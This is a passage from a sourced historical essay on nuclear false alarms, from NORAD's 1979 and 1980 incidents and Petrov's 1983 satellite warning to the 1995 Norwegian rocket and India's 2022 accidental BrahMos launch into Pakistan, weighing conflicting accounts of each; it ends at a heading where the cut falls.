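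Doubts arose within a minute. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to Brzezinski for the president. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received some data straight from the sensors, spotted anomalies in under 60 seconds, and NORAD's own staff began to see inconsistencies at about the same time. The satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing, even though NORAD's display had more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way. Brown wrote that the conference judged the threat spurious in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes until NORAD's assessment, with the test data running for three. (A headline at the National Security Archive has NORAD concluding after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way. A "no" has almost certainly dropped out.)

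NORAD could dismiss the false data mainly because it had independent sensors to check. The data entered the system downstream of the satellites and radars, so both still gave correct readings, and the fact that neither detected a launch was strong evidence that the display was wrong. But the absence of a detection is evidence only if somebody knows the sensor is working. Under the crisis rule that Blair described, NORAD treated an unexplained outage as a sign of attack. If the same test data had appeared in a tense week, with a satellite link down, it could have been much harder to dismiss.

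Low tension between Washington and Moscow also contributed to the early scepticism, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Tension was only relatively low, since relations had worsened over the previous year and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was weeks away, but officers had no particular reason that morning to expect a war.

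Newspapers blamed the November 1979 alarm on someone loading the wrong tape, and many accounts still repeat this. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion and says that software simulating a Soviet attack was being used to test NORAD's computers when its output crossed into the live warning display. Nobody established exactly how. In March 1980 NORAD's commander wrote, in a letter held by the Archive, that four months of investigation had failed to replicate the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. Brown had already assured Carter in November that the failure could not recur, because connecting the test computer without advance warning was now banned. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but was turned down for lack of money. GAO notes that a separate test centre was built after the alarm for $16 million.

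In the Union of Concerned Scientists' account of the 1979 alarm, bomber crews boarded their planes and missile crews went to the highest alert. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces were on "full alert". But Brown told the president that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. His account is compatible with a preliminary warning to the Minuteman crews, but not with bombers starting their engines. That detail probably comes from June 1980, when bombers did start their engines.

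The best-known story about the alarm has a similar problem. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, recounts in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski wanted confirmation before he called Carter, and asked Odom to make sure SAC was launching its planes. Odom rang back to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and did not wake his wife because he believed everyone would be dead in half an hour. A minute before he meant to call the president, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems were reporting no launches.

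Gates attributes the false alarm to exercise tapes, which suggests the call came in November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, and the hour fits well, because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski and may have combined the two incidents. Whatever the date, Brzezinski believed the report and changed his mind only because other sensors did not confirm it.

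On 14 November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He may have read about it in the American press; it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence detected the alert on the day. The US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought Brezhnev had a point. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. The other side can detect fighters and a command plane taking off, and a Soviet officer would have had as much trouble reading American intentions from those flights as NORAD would have had reading Soviet intentions from similar ones.

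### 15 March 1980: real missiles

In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from the Kurile Islands, one of which briefly seemed to threaten North America. The missiles were real, and the warning system detected them correctly. NORAD and the Pentagon convened a Threat Assessment Conference at 9:32 p.m. Washington time on 14 March. SAC had raised its readiness two minutes earlier, and the president's flying command post began to taxi as the call started. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, put the number of missiles at two. Hart and Goldwater give four, all launched from submarines as part of troop training. Odom may have been describing only the missiles whose impact was in question.

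Five more minutes of tracking cleared this alarm, as the projected impact area narrowed to Kamchatka. A second sensor could not have done so, because it would only have confirmed that missiles were in the air. The officers' experience mattered less than it might seem. Odom described launches from that site as "not unusual" and thought the duty officers might have avoided the conference altogether. But he also thought convening it was prudent, and he was probably right, since a launch from a familiar site is not necessarily a test. The officers on the call did not have to work out what the Soviet commanders intended. If a guidance failure had sent one of the missiles on towards Oregon, they would have had to, and five more minutes of tracking would only have made the threat look more definite.

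### May and June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to keep the lines open. For convenience, the messages used the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a 46-cent circuit in the device that prepared the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. A routine message could then reach SAC as a report of 2, 200 or 2,020 missiles.

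NORAD's own staff saw none of this. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, explains that data reached NORAD's screens by a different route. NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other posts. Those posts could check a report of submarine-launched missiles against satellite and radar data that they received directly, but the radars that tracked intercontinental missiles reported only to NORAD.

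On 28 May 1980, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and Fort Ritchie's showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation. The fault came back on 3 June and lasted half an hour. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) reconstructed that night from the Senate report, Brown's memo and a NORAD chronology, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980). The sources differ on times by a minute or so in places.

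| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds |
| 2:27 | SAC's duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything; SAC's screen clears; crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
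| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a Missile Display Conference; soon afterwards a display shows 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have "already impacted" |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the data as false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer upgrades the call to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
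| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports no attack |
| 2:57–2:58 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They gave three reasons: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Only the first reason depended on sensors. The second required someone who knew what a real attack would look like, and the third required officers to compare notes by telephone. The report that 220 missiles had already landed must have been the easiest to dismiss, because the officers reading it were unharmed.

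Podvig finds it hard to see why the alarm went on for so long. If everyone knew by 2:40 that the data were false, there was no evident reason to upgrade the call to a Threat Assessment Conference nine minutes later. The senators accepted that the duty officer did so to end the incident and make sure all parties knew there was no threat. But the upgrade triggered further precautions, so a plane took off over the Pacific after NORAD had called the data false, and stayed up for several hours. The president's flying command post taxied into position near Washington, where a different officer told the crew to hold. Podvig's explanation is that the operators had checklists for an attack but none for a machine producing false data, and did not feel free to improvise one.

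The alarm of 6 June is harder to defend. NORAD had put its computers back into the configuration of 3 June to try to reproduce the fault, and had installed a program meant to catch it. The fault returned, but the program missed it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020. Two minutes later SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. NORAD said almost at once that it had no confidence in the displays, and the Missile Display Conference ended four minutes after the first false reading. SAC stayed on alert for another 13 minutes.

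The concerns behind SAC's quick alert are fair, but they support checking a report against the direct sensor data, which took seconds, before sounding the klaxon. SAC's defenders can say that starting engines is a small and reversible step, that bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape, and that an enemy might choose to attack while the warning system was known to be malfunctioning. Hart and Goldwater called the alert of 3 June prudent, and they worried that controllers who had handled stray data so well might not have recognised a real attack arriving behind it. Brown feared that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a true one. SAC's duty officer had standing instructions to alert the bombers on *any* indication of attack. After June, SAC told him to check the sensor data first under most conditions.

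NORAD also changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. The chip may not explain everything. Podvig points out that randomly replacing zeros with twos cannot produce a 6 or a 9,000. Brown wrote to Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

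### How close the American alarms came

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. GAO wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" (GAO 1985). These verdicts conflict less than they appear to, because a premature reaction might be a bomber taking off, which is far short of a launch order. Brown wrote to Carter on 7 June that he considered the situation very serious. A week later, in a memo that Time excerpted, he saw "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information.

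The senators seem right about the launch order. No sensor detected an attack on 9 November, 3 June or 6 June, and nobody convened the conference that would have brought in the president. But "no chance" is a different claim, and the political scientist Scott Sagan disputes that sort of confidence. The National Security Archive summarises his argument that officers might have been more nervous if one of these alarms had coincided with a real Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis.

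A rough calculation suggests that the coincidence is plausible. Some years later, the American warning system was tracking up to 600 ballistic missile launches a year around the world, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD*. At that rate, the chance of at least one launch in any given half-hour is about 3%. Most of those missiles would have been heading somewhere harmless, but in March the projected impact area of a harmless missile had briefly covered Oregon. A real plume on the satellite display would have removed the officers' best reason in June for disbelieving the warning on their screens.

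Podvig also draws a lesson about AI from the June 1980 alarm. Officers gave weight to a box of random numbers even though their direct sensor displays were empty. He asks what would have happened if the box had instead shown a sophisticated algorithm's assessment. Telephoning NORAD settled the matter in 1980 because its staff could check the sensors. A call would settle less if the staff did not know how the algorithm had reached its assessment.

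### 26 September 1983: five missiles from Montana

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Intel Today's *On This Day* (2025) quotes Petrov's recollection that a siren went off and a red screen showed the word "LAUNCH". The computer reported one American missile, and the count then rose to five. Petrov later said that the computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating.

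The rating, like most of the scene in the bunker, rests on Petrov's word. The alarm itself has some independent support. A semi-official Russian history mentions a serious false alarm in 1983, though it gives the month as July, and the defence minister is said to have spoken sternly to the system's chief designer.

The cause of the alarm is inferred, though the inference is a good one. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out the position of Cosmos 1382, the satellite then monitoring the American missile fields. It was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 km up, and viewed the fields at a shallow angle. The designers had chosen that angle so that sunlight reflected from the ground or low clouds would have to pass through a lot of air, which absorbs infrared light. But when the alarm sounded, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base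 in Montana pointed straight at the sun, an alignment that can occur near the autumn equinox. High clouds over Malmstrom, above most of the absorbing air, could then have reflected sunlight as bright as a missile's plume into the sensor.

On this account, the system reported more launches as one cloud after another reflected the light. All five reports had the same cause, so the later four did not independently confirm the first. A high reliability rating would not have confirmed a launch either, if it measured how closely the light resembled a missile plume.

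Petrov gave several reasons for disbelieving the computer, and they were not equally good at the time he needed them.

- **The number of missiles.** He understood that the United States would open a war with a massive strike, and decided that nobody starts one with five missiles. This reasoning would have failed against an adversary who planned to open with a few.
- **The system.** Petrov was no ordinary watch officer. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department that handled the system's combat algorithms, and he spent most of his time adjusting its software. He knew that the satellites had gone into service in late 1982 before they were fully ready. An officer without that background might well have trusted the screen more.
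- **The radars.** Physics Today notes that the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. But the radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning of a missile that flies for half an hour. For the first quarter of an hour they would have shown nothing even if the attack had been real.

So a second type of sensor would eventually have exposed the false alarm, but Petrov recognized it minutes earlier because he knew the system. How much those minutes mattered depends on what his superiors would have done in that time.

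Petrov's superiors probably knew about the alarm before he reported it, in which case he could not have kept it from them. Popular versions nevertheless present him as the only person between a computer and a nuclear war. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, retelling a 1999 Washington Post story, says his job was to alert his superiors. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov remembered its officers calling him for more information. They write that he "took no action", while later accounts have him reporting up the chain of command that the alarm was false. These versions are consistent if "no action" means that he did not confirm an attack. He told his superiors not to believe the alarm, although the system's designers took pride in leaving the assessment to computers.

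Investigators later questioned Petrov's conduct. He believed they wanted a scapegoat to avoid admitting that the hardware had been rushed into service. The Soviet Union apparently took the technical problem seriously, though. In 1984 it began keeping a backup warning satellite over the eastern Atlantic, so that two satellites would see the American missile fields from very different angles. Sunlight could not blind both at once, but this was not dual phenomenology, because both satellites used infrared.

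Even if Petrov had confirmed the attack, the Soviet Union would still have been several steps from a launch. His report had to pass through the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, and only the General Staff, with the political leadership, could order drastic action. The Soviet Union had also built its forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. In the early 1980s it was moving towards firing while an attack was still under way, but even then it would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own soil. On a satellite warning alone, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which readied the forces to fire but did not order a launch.

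Blair was more pessimistic and expected that Soviet leaders, told of an attack and given a couple of minutes to decide, would have chosen to retaliate. This is hard to rule out, but the argument from Soviet procedure is stronger because it rests on how the forces were designed to operate. The alarm was still dangerous, because a preliminary command would have had Soviet missile forces preparing to fire in a month of high tension, and American intelligence might have seen them doing it.

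## The Norwegian research rocket of 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, Russian warning radars picked up a large rocket climbing off the coast of Norway. The radars tracked it correctly. It was a research rocket, and Norway had told the Russian government about it five weeks earlier, but the radar crews apparently did not know this and raised an alarm. A day later President Boris Yeltsin said he had turned to his nuclear briefcase for the first time, though experts still disagree about whether he did.

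### The rocket and the notice

The rocket was a Black Brant XII, a four-stage sounding rocket, which carries instruments into space and falls back without entering orbit. Norwegian and American scientists launched it from the Andøya range, on an island off northern Norway. They wanted to know what drives a fountain of charged gas that rises thousands of miles from the daytime Arctic sky, according to NASA's *Sounding of the Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region (SCIFER)*. About 600 research rockets had already flown from Andøya, but this one, at six tons, was the largest.

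The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005), a website run by the analyst Pavel Podvig, has published the text of Norway's notice. The Norwegian foreign ministry sent it to embassies in Oslo on 21 December 1994. It said that three rockets, one of them a four-stage Black Brant XII, could be launched on any day between 15 January and 10 February, from five in the morning until noon. It also listed where each stage would come down. The last would land at about 86° north, between the Svalbard islands and the North Pole.

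The ministry wrote the notice mainly for ships. It gave the impact areas to the minute of latitude but left out the rocket's weight, the height it would reach, and the fact that it was larger than any rocket previously launched from Andøya. It also told the embassies that no reply was necessary, so Norway would not have known from their silence if the message had failed to arrive.

The launch window was 27 days long because the scientists were waiting for the right aurora. *SCIFER-Ground-Based Observations* (Deehr) includes a countdown sheet listing the conditions they needed, such as green arcs on a red background and particular satellite readings of the solar wind. They could hold the countdown at two and a half minutes before launch until those conditions were met. Moscow therefore could not have been given a launch time in December, although someone could have telephoned on the morning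 of the launch.

### What the radar saw

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, puts the launch at about 9:24 a.m. Moscow time, which fits an entry on Deehr's sheet. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Missile Attack’ on Russia Was Just a Science Probe* (1995) gives the landing time, citing a Russian air defence source whom the news agency Interfax quoted that day. The least certain time is when Russian officers decided the rocket was harmless. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* says this took about eight minutes but does not specify from when. The table counts from launch.

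| Moscow time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:24 a.m. | The rocket leaves Andøya |
| Next few minutes | Russian radar detects it, and officers raise an alarm |
| Perhaps 9:32 | Officers conclude that it is harmless |
| About 9:37 | The rocket reaches the top of its path, about 1,450 km up |
| 9:44 | The scientists lose its radio signal |
| 9:48 | It comes down in the Arctic |
| 4:15 p.m. | A military source tells Interfax that Russia has intercepted a combat missile |
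| About 5:05 p.m. | Interfax quotes a second source, who says the missile landed outside Russia |
| Next day | Yeltsin says he used his briefcase |

The radar that picked up the rocket stood near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula in north-western Russia. The rocket had dropped its first two stages by the time it rose above the radar's horizon. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, the third and fourth stages looked alarming because their position and speed resembled those of the first and second stages of a Trident, the ballistic missile that American submarines carry. The radar could measure only position and speed because its resolution was too low to show how big the stages were. The nosecone also came off at about the same height and speed as a Trident's would.

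A computer compared the track with its stored patterns and classified the rocket as a combat missile. Interfax reported that three Russian warning systems had detected the launch, according to The Moscow Times' *False Report Of Missile Attack Sets Off Alarm*. If so, the extra detections strengthened the evidence that the rocket was real, but not the evidence that it was a Trident.

The rocket was flying north, away from Russia, but a missile's destination is unclear while its engines burn. General Anatoly Sokolov of the Russian warning service later said that on a more efficient path the rocket could have flown 3,500 km, which he gave as the distance to Moscow. Moscow is only about 1,850 km from Andøya, so it was well within that range. After its engines stopped, the rocket coasted into the corridor that American missiles from North Dakota would cross on their way to Moscow, according to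 Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015).

### Why one missile was enough to worry about

Petrov had dismissed a warning of five missiles in 1983 because he expected an American attack to be massive. The officers of 1995 had reason to take even a single missile seriously, because a Trident could set off a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere and blind Russia's radars just before the main attack. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects several Russian accounts that mention this fear. One of them, from the newspaper Nezavisimaya Gazeta, says the military was studying this scenario at the time. Russian planners had thus already stopped assuming that an attack would begin with many missiles.

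The crews also had personal reasons to report what they saw. In 1987 a German teenager, Mathias Rust, had flown a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside the Kremlin. Nikolay Devyanin, a specialist on the warning system, recalled that the duty officers did not want to become scapegoats for another Rust, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018). They had no time to ask for advice, so they followed their instructions. An officer could cite those instructions to defend reporting a false alarm, but not to defend withholding a real one.

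The alert ended because of the rocket's path. The air defence source told Interfax that once officers had observed the trajectory, they could see that the rocket would land outside Russia. An officer at a warning station later gave Izvestia a similar account, saying that it was heading for Spitsbergen, in the Svalbard islands. The same kind of evidence had shown that the Soviet training missiles of March 1980 were not a threat.

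The rocket's course away from Russia was weaker evidence of harmlessness in 1995, because the officers were worried about a nuclear explosion in space meant to blind Russia. Such an explosion can damage electronics everywhere below it within its line of sight, so the missile need not have been heading for Russia. It was more reassuring that nothing exploded and no second missile followed. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History adds that Russian satellites still had round-the-clock coverage of the American land-based missile fields and would have shown whether a larger attack was under way. Those satellites would have been less useful for detecting a salvo from other submarines.

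A popular version has the leaders watching until the last stage fell into the sea. It appears in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). But the rocket took 24 minutes to come down, and Russian procedure allowed about ten for a decision. If the alert really lasted eight minutes from launch, it ended while the rocket was still climbing. (The same account says the Russian press took a week to report the incident, when Interfax had put out a garbled story that afternoon.)

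Some people in Moscow remained suspicious even after the rocket had landed. Defence ministry sources knew where it had come from and where it had gone, but told Interfax it was too soon to say whether the launch had been meant to test Russia's radars.

### What happened to the notice

Norway's notice of the launch almost certainly reached Russia, although many retellings say it did not. The Moscow Times reported that a Russian government spokesman, Valery Grishin, said at the time that Norway had fully informed Moscow. The notice was lost somewhere between the government and the radar operators.

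Podvig has offered two explanations. The simpler one is that the notice got lost in the bureaucracy and never reached the warning crews. The other, which he raised in 2005, is that someone registered the notice but assumed it was for one more small rocket from a range that had launched hundreds, so nobody prepared the operators for a big one. By 2025 he thought the first explanation was the most likely, and that the rocket's unusual size might have contributed. Russia has never published an inquiry that would settle the question.

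The two explanations call for different fixes. If the notice got lost, Norway needed a channel that reached the warning centre. If somebody read it and filed it, a faster channel would not have helped, because the notice did not say that this rocket would fly much higher than the others. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

Norway's next comparable launch was in January 1999, again after notifying Russia. Russian radar detected the rocket, and officials declared it harmless the same day, according to the Jamestown Foundation. It was probably carrying CAPER, the follow-up experiment that NASA was preparing to fly on another Black Brant XII. This single launch is weak evidence that anyone had fixed the notification process, because the radar crews would almost certainly have remembered 1995.

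### Did Yeltsin open the briefcase?

The Russian briefcase, the Cheget, is a communications terminal. The president can use it to confer with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and together they can send the preliminary command, which readies the forces but does not launch missiles. Accounts in which Yeltsin had minutes to decide whether to push a button therefore misdescribe the equipment.

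The Federation of American Scientists gives the fullest dramatic account. In this version, the radar crew reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination, and a duty general received the report on a special terminal and sent it to the top of the chain of command. All three briefcases sounded an alert, Yeltsin and his advisers began an emergency teleconference, and the strategic forces received a signal to raise their readiness. The Federation estimates that the Russians recognised their mistake perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a response.

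Much of this seems to come from David Hoffman's March 1998 article in the Washington Post. A senator had it reprinted in the Congressional Record (1998), and the Federation of American Scientists lists that day's Senate proceedings among its sources. The number of retellings is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

Later writers made stronger claims. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Joseph Cirincione, an arms control advocate, wrote in 2013 that Yeltsin's senior officers had advised him to launch, though he introduced this with "we believe". EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, says on a history page that Russia almost launched a nuclear attack. Smithsonian magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* reports that submarine commanders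 received orders to prepare for a nuclear response.

Podvig rates the danger of the incident at three out of ten. He doubts that Yeltsin used the briefcase that day, because no well-informed source without a stake in the story has confirmed it. He thinks it plausible that officials staged a demonstration for Yeltsin a day later, but his evidence for this is thin, since he cites only a private message from Bruce Blair in 2014, nearly 20 years after the event. Podvig has also changed his mind. *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, his PONARS Eurasia memo for the tenth anniversary, says the alarm seems to have gone all the way up the chain of command before the military identified the rocket.

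The possible motives lend some support to the claim that the incident was staged. Russia was fighting a bloody war in Chechnya that had damaged its reputation as a military power, and Kommersant suggested within two days that Yeltsin had mentioned the briefcase to remind the West of his nuclear weapons. The officers also had a motive, because Izvestia reported that the Strategic Missile Forces were trying to take over parts of the warning system, and a dramatic detection let the existing operators show how useful they were. But officials who called the incident trivial, such as Vladimir Dvorkin, who ran a defence ministry research institute, also had a reputation to protect. None of the accounts from inside the Russian command comes from a disinterested witness with documents.

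There is a little evidence of how Russian forces responded. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the alarm had activated the briefcase automatically but reportedly never reached the launch crews. James Woolsey told Congress in 1996 that there had been "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert", and spoke of "strategic inquisitiveness". Woolsey had left his post as head of the CIA two weeks before the launch, so he was not in charge when the reports came in, but he had less reason than the Russians to distort the account. Both descriptions are consistent with a brief rise in readiness, but not with forces about to fire.

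Podvig's better argument, which holds wherever the briefcase was, is that the Russian system was not built to launch in response to a single missile. Russia had inherited the Soviet practice, already in place at the time of Petrov's alarm, of waiting for nuclear explosions on home soil. Citing a 2002 interview with Gennady Khromov, a former Soviet defence official, Podvig adds that Soviet leaders might have held back even after a single detonation, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. Under the standard procedure, Yeltsin could at most have issued the preliminary command, and no account claims that he did.

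Soviet crews and commanders had also handled similar alarms before. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official. The exercise data showed a Chinese missile attack. The alarm reached the General Staff, and the warning army's command centre then called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 command centres of the missile forces an order to go on combat alert. One obeyed, and the others recognised the mistake. This is encouraging, but the safeguard was partly that officers had learned to distrust their equipment, and it would weaken if the equipment improved.

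I agree with Podvig on the likelihood of a launch but take no position on the briefcase. His argument has a gap in the blinding scenario, where a leader who believes he is about to lose his radars has a reason not to wait for explosions, even if waiting is standard procedure. In January 1995 relations with Washington were good enough that few people in Moscow can have expected an attack. The same track during a severe crisis would have made the theory of a blinding attack much harder to dismiss.

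Russian doctrine now openly mentions launch on warning. In the 2020 version, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it received reliable data that ballistic missiles were attacking it or its allies. A 2024 amendment added a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons as another ground. Podvig thinks the underlying procedures have probably changed little and that the wording may be meant to make an attacker uncertain. A single research rocket should not meet the conditions for nuclear use, provided somebody recognises it as a research rocket.

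### Launch notices and the centre that never opened

Washington and Moscow already had two agreements that dealt with unexpected missiles. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. In 1988 they agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the date, launch area and impact area. Each notice is valid for four days, which is much easier for a radar crew to use than Norway's 27-day window. The notices go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in the two capitals that pass such messages.

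The 1988 agreement did not help in 1995 because it covers only the two countries' own strategic missiles. Norway was not a party, and a sounding rocket is not a strategic missile, though it can look like one on radar.

The 2002 Hague Code of Conduct fills part of the gap. More than 140 states, including the United States, Russia and Norway, have agreed under it to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance. Austria runs the office that circulates the notices. The Code is a political commitment, without legal force or inspectors. Its text does not mention sounding rockets, though some members announce those as well. China and Pakistan have not joined, but Russia and China have exchanged launch notices under their own agreement since 2009, and India and Pakistan have an agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile tests.

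A more ambitious remedy would have let each side see the other's warning data. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to this in principle in September 1998, and in June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. American and Russian officers there would have worked side by side, comparing the launches their two systems detected. A trial run had already worked around New Year 2000, when Russian officers joined American ones at an air base in Colorado in case the millennium computer bug produced false warnings. The permanent centre had a building, a former kindergarten, but talks stalled over taxes and liability, and the centre never opened.

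The centre might have been useful in 1995. An American satellite could probably have seen the rocket's plume in the first minute and placed the launch at Andøya, a known civilian range, before the rocket rose into the Russian radar's view. But data from a possible attacker are reliable only if the attacker is honest, and a Russian officer who suspected an American first strike would have had little reason to believe an American colleague who told him not to worry. Most launches are innocent, though, and in those cases the officer could have used the centre to ask what had been launched.

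| Arrangement | Would it have covered the 1995 rocket? | Effect of New START's expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 agreement on unidentified objects | Yes, if Russia thought it risked nuclear war | None; it has no end date |
| 1988 launch notification agreement | No | None; it is a separate agreement |
| Hague Code of Conduct | Only if Norway chose to announce a sounding rocket | None; it is not tied to the treaty |
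| Joint Data Exchange Center | Yes, had it existed | None; it never opened |

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. It required both sides to exchange data on their forces and allow inspections, but Russia had stopped doing both by early 2023. When Russia suspended its participation in the treaty that February, it said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. It also used the Risk Reduction Center channel to warn Washington shortly before its Oreshnik strike on Ukraine in 2024. Outsiders cannot easily check how faithfully either side sends the routine notices, because governments rarely publish them. None of these arrangements governs what a government does with a notice after receiving it, and Norway's notice was lost at that stage.

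## India's accidental missile launch into Pakistan in 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian missile crossed into Pakistan, flew another 124 km and crashed near Mian Channu, a town in Punjab province. It was unarmed and hurt nobody, and two days later India said it had fired the missile by accident. Unlike the Norwegian rocket of 1995, a scientific instrument that resembled a weapon, this was a weapon, and it came down inside the territory of a nuclear-armed rival. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* calls the launch almost certainly a historical first, though it notes that a stray Soviet missile landed in China in 1986.

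Neither government named the missile at the time, but its speed, range and debris pointed to a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. US Air Force intelligence lists the BrahMos as conventional, while Pakistani officials believe it can carry a nuclear warhead.

### Seven minutes in the air

Pakistan's air force published its account of the missile's track the next evening. The table combines times from the Federation of American Scientists with details from the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2022).

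| Pakistani time | What the missile did | What Pakistani officers could tell |
|---|---|---|
| 6:43:43 p.m. | Appears on Pakistani screens 104 km inside India, at 40,000 feet, flying south-west | Something very fast is in Indian airspace |
| About 6:45 | Turns north-west after another 70–80 km | It may be coming to Pakistan |
| 6:46:45 | Crosses the border | It has entered Pakistan, alone |
| 6:50:29 | Crashes near Mian Channu | It has not set off a warhead |

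The time of the turn is an estimate based on the speed Pakistan reported, between Mach 2.5 and Mach 3. That speed does not fit the last part of the flight, when the missile covered 124 km over Pakistan in three minutes and 44 seconds. Its average speed there was about 2,000 km/h, while Mach 2.5 at that height is about 2,650 km/h. The missile may have slowed as it came down, or one of the published figures may be wrong.

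The flight was dangerous even without a warhead. Airliners in the area were flying between 35,000 and 42,000 feet, according to Dawn's report of the briefing, and India had issued no warning to pilots.

### What Pakistan's officers could infer

For the first minute and a half of the missile's flight, Pakistani officers had little reason to expect an attack. Officials later said it had probably been heading for the Mahajan firing range in Rajasthan, which would have made the flight an ordinary Indian test. After the missile turned, the officers had about five minutes before it hit the ground.

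Tracking had resolved the alarms of March 1980 and January 1995, but it was less useful in 2022. A cruise missile, unlike a ballistic one, keeps its engine running and can turn again, so Pakistani officers could not rule out any target within its remaining range. The track also did not show whether it carried a warhead. The officers did not know for certain what the object was. Early press reports described a crashed trainer aircraft or drone. At the briefing a day later, the military spokesman said he was still not sure what the object was, according to MalaysiaNow (2022). He called it "most probably a missile" and "certainly unarmed".

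Press reports later said Pakistan had considered striking back but held off because it judged the launch to be an accident. The analyst Frank O'Donnell told South Asian Voices (2022) that officers might have reached that judgement because India had launched one missile rather than dozens, its forces were making no matching movements, and there was no burst of military radio traffic. These are reasonable grounds for doubting an attack.

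Pakistan gave an exact time and place for the launch, so O'Donnell also suggested that it had been watching the site closely and might have seen that the missile was unarmed. This is doubtful, because Pakistan may have had the wrong place. Its air force put the launch near Sirsa, but Indian officials put it near Ambala, almost 175 km away. The Federation of American Scientists considers Ambala more likely because it has a known BrahMos base. A year later, the Pakistani foreign ministry's *Pakistan reiterates its concern on India’s irresponsible firing of BrahMos supersonic missile* (2023) named a third place, Suratgarh. If the missile was launched from Ambala, it had been flying for three or four minutes when Pakistan first detected it near Sirsa.

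### Why it ended quietly

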